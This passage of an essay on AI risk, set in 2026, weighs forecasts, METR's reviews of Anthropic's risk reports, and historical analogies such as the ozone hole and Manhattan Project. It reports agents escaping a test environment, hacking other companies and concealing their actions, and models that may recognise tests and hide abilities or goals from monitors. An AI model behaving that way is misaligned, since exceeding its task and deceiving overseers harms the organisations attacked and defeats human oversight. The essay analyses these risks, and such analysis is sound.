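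Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a 2025 scenario called "AI 2027", moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI. Previously, even the member who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, which is very hard to reconcile with the panel's median of 2050.

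The argument starts from METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If the total speed-up is a factor of 2, AI accounts for a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end, which would imply very different dates.

There are good reasons to be cautious about a forecast that depends so much on one estimate for one company. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central number. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters' record is mixed too. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later revised that figure to 75%. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*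 shows that members of the group moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

Some outside researchers are less sure that the feedback loop will work. In September, before METR published its estimate, Peter Slattery, who studies the future of computing at MIT, said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about how feasible the loop was (ABC News, *What are the top threats posed by AI*, 2026).

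METR's estimate does not remove that doubt. AI that writes code and runs experiments quickly could double a company's pace while people still supply the ideas. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to supply the ideas too, so the 2027 forecast requires more than a continued speed-up. A direct test would be to give models research problems that people solved too recently for the solutions to be in the models' training data. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the abilities needed for AI research were getting harder to measure.

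### Agents that went beyond their tasks

Evidence about how well companies could control AI came from accidents. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, and companies often run many at once. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about 700 agents had escaped from a closed testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents exchanged thousands of messages and tried to hide what they had done, according to ABC News. They were trying to complete a test, and nobody had asked them to attack anyone. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August.

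A handful of incidents cannot show how common such behaviour is without a count of the tasks that agents completed without trouble.

Sceptics can fairly reply that the damage was small and that in the Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta cases the companies had removed safeguards to test the models' limits. Removing the safeguards explains how the agents could break in, but not why they pursued aims nobody had given them and concealed what they did. Krystal Jackson, who directs AI security work at the Institute for Security and Technology, told ABC News that next time vague instructions might lead a swarm to attack hospitals.

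The Hugging Face break-in also counts against LeCun's expectation that defenders will have AI as good as the attacker's. ABC11 reports that one of the models involved was more capable than those OpenAI had released, so Hugging Face could not have bought one as good.

### METR's review of Anthropic's safety case

A company's claim that its models are safe enough to use depends on whether those models are aligned, meaning they pursue the aims their developers intend. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating to low in its *Risk Report*.

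In that report, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if those judgments were wrong. It admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This could undermine more than one of its claims, since a model that recognises a test could hide both its abilities and its goals.

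*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) gave METR's assessment of that argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the report's methodology.

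In November METR assessed another danger covered in the same report, that AI would take over AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Both camps can cite the review, because it is good evidence against an imminent catastrophe from the July models but less reassuring about later ones, which are likely to be more capable.

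METR's independence is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic socially and dependent on the company for access. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review but did not use it, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company's feedback changed none of their conclusions. These ties did not stop METR from questioning Anthropic's methods and threshold, but a regulator with legal powers would not have needed the company's permission to publish.

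### The warnings of September 2026

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be two years away and that disaster was plausible but not inevitable, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, days after an employee had resigned over safety, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned swarm would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

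Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but he now believed that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three parts: placing outside evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, getting companies in democracies to agree on common limits, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first.

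Altman agreed that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and Elon Musk also responded favourably. Others doubted the danger or the source of the warning. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that he had not seen a compelling account of how AI could cause human extinction. He expected shortages of chips and good data to stop models from improving themselves beyond human control. He was more worried that a malicious person would use AI to make a biological weapon.

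These positions lead to predictions, some easier to test than others. If Das is right, progress should slow as companies run short of chips and data. METR's November estimate is evidence against a slowdown so far, subject to the caveat about redacted evidence. Amodei's deadline falls between March and September 2027, but he said only that a swarm could be capable of the attack by then, so the absence of an attack would not prove him wrong.

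In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown might suit a company already ahead. This possible self-interest is a strong reason not to let Amodei set the pace, but it is irrelevant to whether 700 agents broke into Hugging Face.

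### What lawmakers and companies have done

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), given at a hearing on September 30, METR's president urged lawmakers to work from reliable information about what AI systems had done. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic was a variation on the Frontier Act, another proposal for regulating AI. Mowshowitz considered the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but thought it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing no bill.

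Altman wanted companies to start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation, according to ABC11. Amodei thought some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need the government's support. Agreement between rival countries looks even harder, since Beijing criticized Amodei's call to curb China's AI development.

Companies have begun to let outsiders examine how they use their own models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents working inside the companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's October review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. For the November assessments, Anthropic also shared extensive unpublished data, but it could still redact what METR published.

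## Which lessons carry over to AI

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, popularized the comparison between AI and the early weeks of COVID-19. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asked readers to think back to February 2020, when stockpiling toilet paper still looked eccentric. He thought the world was again in the "this seems overblown" phase, this time of something much bigger than COVID-19. His evidence was mostly personal. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product. He warned more about jobs and savings than about extinction.

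Sam Altman made the same comparison in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), a discussion recorded in April. In early 2020, OpenAI's researchers watched Covid case numbers every day and planned to work from home, and a journalist mocked them for it. Altman remembered walking through the city in a mask one cold night while people in restaurants breathed in each other's faces. He said AI had brought back the same feeling, and suggested that working on exponential growth helps people recognise it.

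People on the other side use the pandemic too. *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. Vice President JD Vance compared the excitement over AI and the attempts to regulate it with governments' response to COVID-19, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). One side remembers the weeks lost in February 2020 and the other remembers the restrictions that followed, so the comparison alone doesn't show which side is right about AI.

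Critics of Shumer's essay also object that AI does not spread like a virus. Pavón points out in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that COVID-19 spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI has to pass through markets, purchasing departments and liability rules. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, call AI a tool that people direct, and complain that opening with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten readers. Altman later gave evidence for Pavón's side when he conceded, in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time*, that the economy has "so much inertia" and that the industry had been too ambitious about timing.

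Companies' slowness to adopt AI is a good reason to doubt Shumer's forecast about jobs, but it does little to answer the fear of losing control. The agents that broke into other companies in 2026 did not need those companies to adopt them first.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that nobody has shown how harm from AI depends on its abilities. In February 2020, epidemiologists could calculate the danger of COVID-19 because they had estimated how fast it spread, and twice as many infections meant roughly twice as many deaths. AI's abilities are also growing fast, but no measurement shows that a model that can complete tasks twice as long is twice as dangerous.

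Altman's early alarm about COVID-19 is also only one case, which is limited evidence of his foresight. AI insiders do have an advantage that people who worried early in 2020 lacked, because they see models before anyone else. That is a reason to believe them about what the models can do. They have been worse at predicting the consequences. Altman had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 than occurred, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*.

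### What could play the part of the 1987 flights

The 1987 flights could settle what caused the ozone hole because the hole already existed and the rival theories predicted different amounts of chlorine monoxide inside it. No catastrophe caused by AI has occurred, so researchers can only test steps that could lead to one, as chemists did with CFCs before 1985.

Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy to questions such as how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from its failures. Researchers could test one part of LeCun's case, his expectation that AI assistants will protect people from manipulation by other AI systems. They could have a strong model try to persuade volunteers who have such an assistant, record how often it succeeds, and repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If LeCun is right, the success rate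 should stay low as both the persuading models and the assistants improve. A steady rise would suggest that the assistants are falling behind.

Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can guarantee safety forever is harder to test, because no finite experiment can refute it. But a government needs to know the rate of failure, not whether it is exactly zero, and his argument is equally consistent with high and low rates. A 1% chance of unrecoverable failure each year adds up to about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), while a 1 in 10,000 chance each year adds up to about 1%.

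Testing can set an upper limit on a failure rate. If a system completes N independent trials without a failure, the true rate is probably below about 3/N, by the usual 95% standard, so 30 million clean trials would suggest a rate below 1 in 10 million. Nobody could run that many trials on a volcano, but developers can run an AI agent repeatedly. However, a model may recognise a test and behave well only then, in which case even millions of clean trials would not limit its failure rate in real use. Ozone researchers did not have this problem, because chlorine monoxide does not change when an aircraft measures it. AI researchers therefore first need a way to show that a model can't tell a test from real work. Both sides of the debate could want this, whatever they expect it to reveal.

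The two sides would also have to agree beforehand on what evidence would count. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them, but that leaves open whether a break-in would count if the company had removed the safeguards first. A usable agreement might require, for example, evidence that agents working with their normal safeguards hid an unauthorised action from their monitors in more than one task in 10,000, as judged by a named outside laboratory before the end of 2027. Without terms like these, a new incident would probably leave the two sides still arguing, as the first measurements from McMurdo did.

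### Companies that warn and sell

CFC manufacturers played down the hazard of their product, so outsiders knew to assume it was greater than the manufacturers said. AI companies sell their product while describing it as a possible threat to humanity, so it is harder to tell which way to correct their claims.

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that warnings of existential risk are good for AI companies' business. In December 1953, American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and chose to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Other industries copied them, and even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. In this account, AI companies found a better method, talking about future harms to draw attention away from present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. Executives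 including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new models in March 2023, but none observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the language of extinction and praised the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

Others suspect the reverse, that companies want regulation because it would keep out competitors. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Vance called their requests for it "a bit of a Trojan horse". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes Marc Andreessen, who has his own interests as an AI investor, describing some of those who warn as "self-interested opportunists" hoping for a cartel. The same companies could want weak rules on present harms and strict ones on new rivals, but neither critic has shown that this is why they warn. Kayser-Bril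 infers the motive from who benefited, and says the executives probably never agreed on a plan.

One reply is that the warning is older than the companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control, according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*. Another is that some of those who warn have given up jobs in the industry, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and wrote that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Altman has complained that people building AI made it seem scary by talking about a 25% chance of destroying the world, which suggests that he, at least, doesn't think such talk helps sales.

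The philosopher Huw Price defends the warnings on different grounds. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he criticises a *Nature* editorial that called talk of extinction a magician's sleight of hand that suited technology firms. He argues that people with something to lose often attack the character of those who warn, and that decision-makers should ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. They do bear on it when the person warning is a chief executive, so Price's defence works much better for Hinton or a university professor than for Amodei or Altman.

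If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is no evidence either way. An outsider should then disregard it, without concluding that the danger is unreal. The missed moratorium is also weak evidence of whether companies were sincere, because a cynical company would have carried on, and so would a sincere one that expected its rivals to continue even if it stopped. A company would give better evidence of sincerity by accepting a binding limit that its rivals did not face.

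Just as there was reason to distrust DuPont's advice to wait, there is reason to distrust what AI companies often conclude after warning of a risk, which is that their own safeguards are adequate or that voluntary rules will be enough. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January 2026 warning "also reads as a positioning statement", but a reader can agree and still check the evidence in the warning.

### Whether a treaty like Montreal could work

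The Montreal Protocol began with modest limits and tightened them. Several features of the CFC industry made that possible, and AI shares only some of them.

| CFCs in 1987 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Five companies in four countries dominated production | A handful of companies lead, but others follow and some release their models openly |
| Substitutes were on the way | Specialised tools could replace a general model for some uses only |
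| Governments could count tonnes, and chemists could measure the gases in the air | Governments could count chips, but abilities show up only in tests |
| Chlorine built up over decades | Abilities change greatly within a year or two |

The small number of producers is the most promising similarity. Even Chilson and Frazier, who oppose new restrictions, accept that a handful of laboratories lead the development of the most advanced AI. But Altman said in April that safety is no longer a matter of controlling a very small number of AI systems. He expected openly available models to become good at finding security holes soon, whatever the leading companies did with their own. If so, limits on those companies would give defenders time to repair their software but would not remove the hazard.

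Substitutes mattered because they gave DuPont something to sell under a treaty. An AI company that accepts a limit gets no such compensation unless the limit hurts its rivals more, which is what Vance and Andreessen suspect. Governments could possibly avoid this problem by regulating AI sector by sector, as Lind suggests. He insists that there is no "one" AI, only tools with particular uses in medicine, commerce or defence. His approach is sensible for harms that come from how people use a product, but it does not cover an agent that breaks out of its developer's testing environment before any hospital or bank has bought it.

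The most serious difference is speed. Reviews every four years, as under the Montreal Protocol, would be too slow for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that four years earlier models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He contrasts this pace with the slowness of political institutions. A staged measure for AI would therefore have to tighten when a model reaches a certain test result, not on a fixed date, and it could be no more reliable than the tests.

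Biologists once began with strict limits on a new kind of research and relaxed them later. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. AI Impacts reports that scientists observed the moratorium even though they disagreed about the danger. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with guidelines in 1975, and over the following decades the rules loosened as the work proved mostly safe. Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks but "had no data as a basis for deciding", so caution was sensible.

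The US National Institutes of Health enforced Asilomar's rules by making them a condition of funding. The leading AI companies raise their money privately, so no public funder can enforce rules on them in this way. A biologist who paused also lost less than a company that pauses while its competitors continue.

Some first steps need none of these conditions. Adrien Ecoffet, a researcher at OpenAI, described a proposal to copy aviation, where crews report even minor near misses to a shared database so that other airlines can learn from them. LeCun and Yampolskiy could both support such reporting, which would take few resources and supply the missing count of how often AI agents go beyond their tasks.

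### Whether there is a second try

Most safety rules are written in response to accidents. Yampolskiy argues that learning from accidents fails for superintelligent AI, because people can recover from a security breach but not from extinction. LeCun replies that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, with threats and defenses continually adapting to each other.

Those who want to rely on existing law assume that LeCun is right. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, noted that law enforcers can already charge companies and their executives for releasing dangerous products. The threat of prosecution may deter carelessness, but prosecution comes after the harm and would be impossible if AI killed everyone.

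The best reply to Yampolskiy is that smaller failures will come first and give people time to learn. The incidents of 2026 support this, since the Associated Press and others could report agents acting on their own while the damage was still limited. How much time people get depends on how common small failures are compared with large ones. If 99 failures in 100 are small enough to recover from, there is about a 10% chance that the first ten include a catastrophic one, and about a 63% chance that the first hundred do. People would have to learn quickly, and what they learned would have to reduce large failures as well as small ones. If training against visible misbehaviour also taught models to conceal it, small failures would become rarer while the risk of a large one stayed the same.

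Past hazards did not always begin with small warnings; Antarctic ozone, for example, collapsed suddenly. Even when a warning comes, people may fail to heed it. Officials became more reassuring about beef after the first cat died. Price gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 when cold seals in its booster rockets failed. Engineers at Thiokol, the firm that supplied the seals, had predicted a catastrophe in a memo about six months earlier, and they argued for hours against launching the next day. Their managers first agreed, then gave way under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said its target was no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but engineers interviewed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

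Smaller failures have come first with AI, as the optimists expected, but that helps only if someone has the authority to stop work in response. NASA had such people, and they made the wrong decision. Price observed in 2023 that the institutions did not yet exist for AI.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, some physicists feared that the heat of an explosion would set off a chain reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. They could not settle the question with a test explosion, because if they were right, nobody would survive it.

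The scientists could calculate whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Such a fire can spread only if atomic nuclei in the heated air fuse and release energy faster than the air loses it. The physics was understood well enough for the scientists to calculate both rates, and they concluded that the bomb was safe to test in this respect.

Accounts differ about how small they thought the risk was. Arthur Compton, who led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory, told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability and wrote that ignition was "simply impossible". AI Impacts thinks the three-in-a-million limit was probably Compton's own, because Buck published it in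 1959 and he never disputed it before he died in 1962.

Both men may have been right about different things. Bethe was describing the result of the calculation. Anyone deciding whether to explode the bomb also had to consider that the calculation might be wrong, as the hydrogen bubble calculation at Three Mile Island was.

Physicists faced a similar fear in 1999, when newspapers reported that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might destroy the Earth. This time they had an observation as well as a theory, since cosmic rays have struck the moon for billions of years without destroying it. A committee used this evidence to calculate upper limits on the chance of disaster, which ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000 depending on the assumptions. A separate group, in a report published by CERN, the European physics laboratory, derived a limit of 2 in 100 million and called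 the experiment safe. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that even a risk at that limit would mean 120 expected deaths over ten years, and that no one would allow an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

AI researchers have neither kind of evidence. AI Impacts notes that they have no agreed method for calculating the risk, because no theory of intelligence is as solid as nuclear physics. It also notes that nobody has observed a system more capable than all humans. The closest equivalent to the moon evidence is what happened to other species after humans arrived, but that is a single case, and it involves creatures that evolved rather than machines that people trained.

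The habit of setting a limit first does carry over to AI. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree on an acceptable risk well before it began. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a rough upper bound for AI. A risk of that size to eight billion people would still mean 800 expected deaths. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, which is 400 times Compton's limit. That comparison is rough, since Compton was considering one explosion and the sceptics most of a century, and people are bad at telling one tiny probability from another. Still, the sceptics' estimate doesn't show that the risk is small enough to ignore.

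Price's principle is that the worse the possible outcome, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. Applying it costs little if taking a risk seriously means paying for an independent study, as Brookhaven did, even if a few of the disasters studied turn out to be imaginary. If it means halting the work, any disaster someone can imagine would be enough to stop it.

### Past technologies as guides

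Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, doubt that the history of technology can settle the argument. They think the underlying disagreement is about history itself. People who expect AI to transform society tend to think technological change keeps accelerating, while sceptics see no law that it must. Technical knowledge of current models doesn't show which view is right. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

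Extrapolating from past growth can mislead. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams took the rate at which coal production was doubling and generalized it into a "Law of Acceleration". He later applied the law to thought, predicting that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that a faster-growing one always takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. But we can't know from past successions that the next one will arrive on time.

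Sceptics rely on history in the same way when they compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, so anyone who starts from that example will expect AI to spread slowly, while someone who starts from COVID-19 will expect it to spread within weeks. The choice of example largely determines the forecast, and people usually choose it after they have formed an opinion.

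Fisher and Severini go too far in treating the dispute as mainly philosophical. Researchers can measure how quickly AI is speeding up its own development, and they have learned more about it since Fisher and Severini's paper appeared in January 2025. Past cases are also more useful for some purposes than for others. Adams used coal to predict a date. The ozone dispute offers no basis for predicting a date for AI, but it shows that waiting for visible damage is a bad plan when the cause builds up unseen. Anyone applying this lesson to AI can check whether that condition holds.
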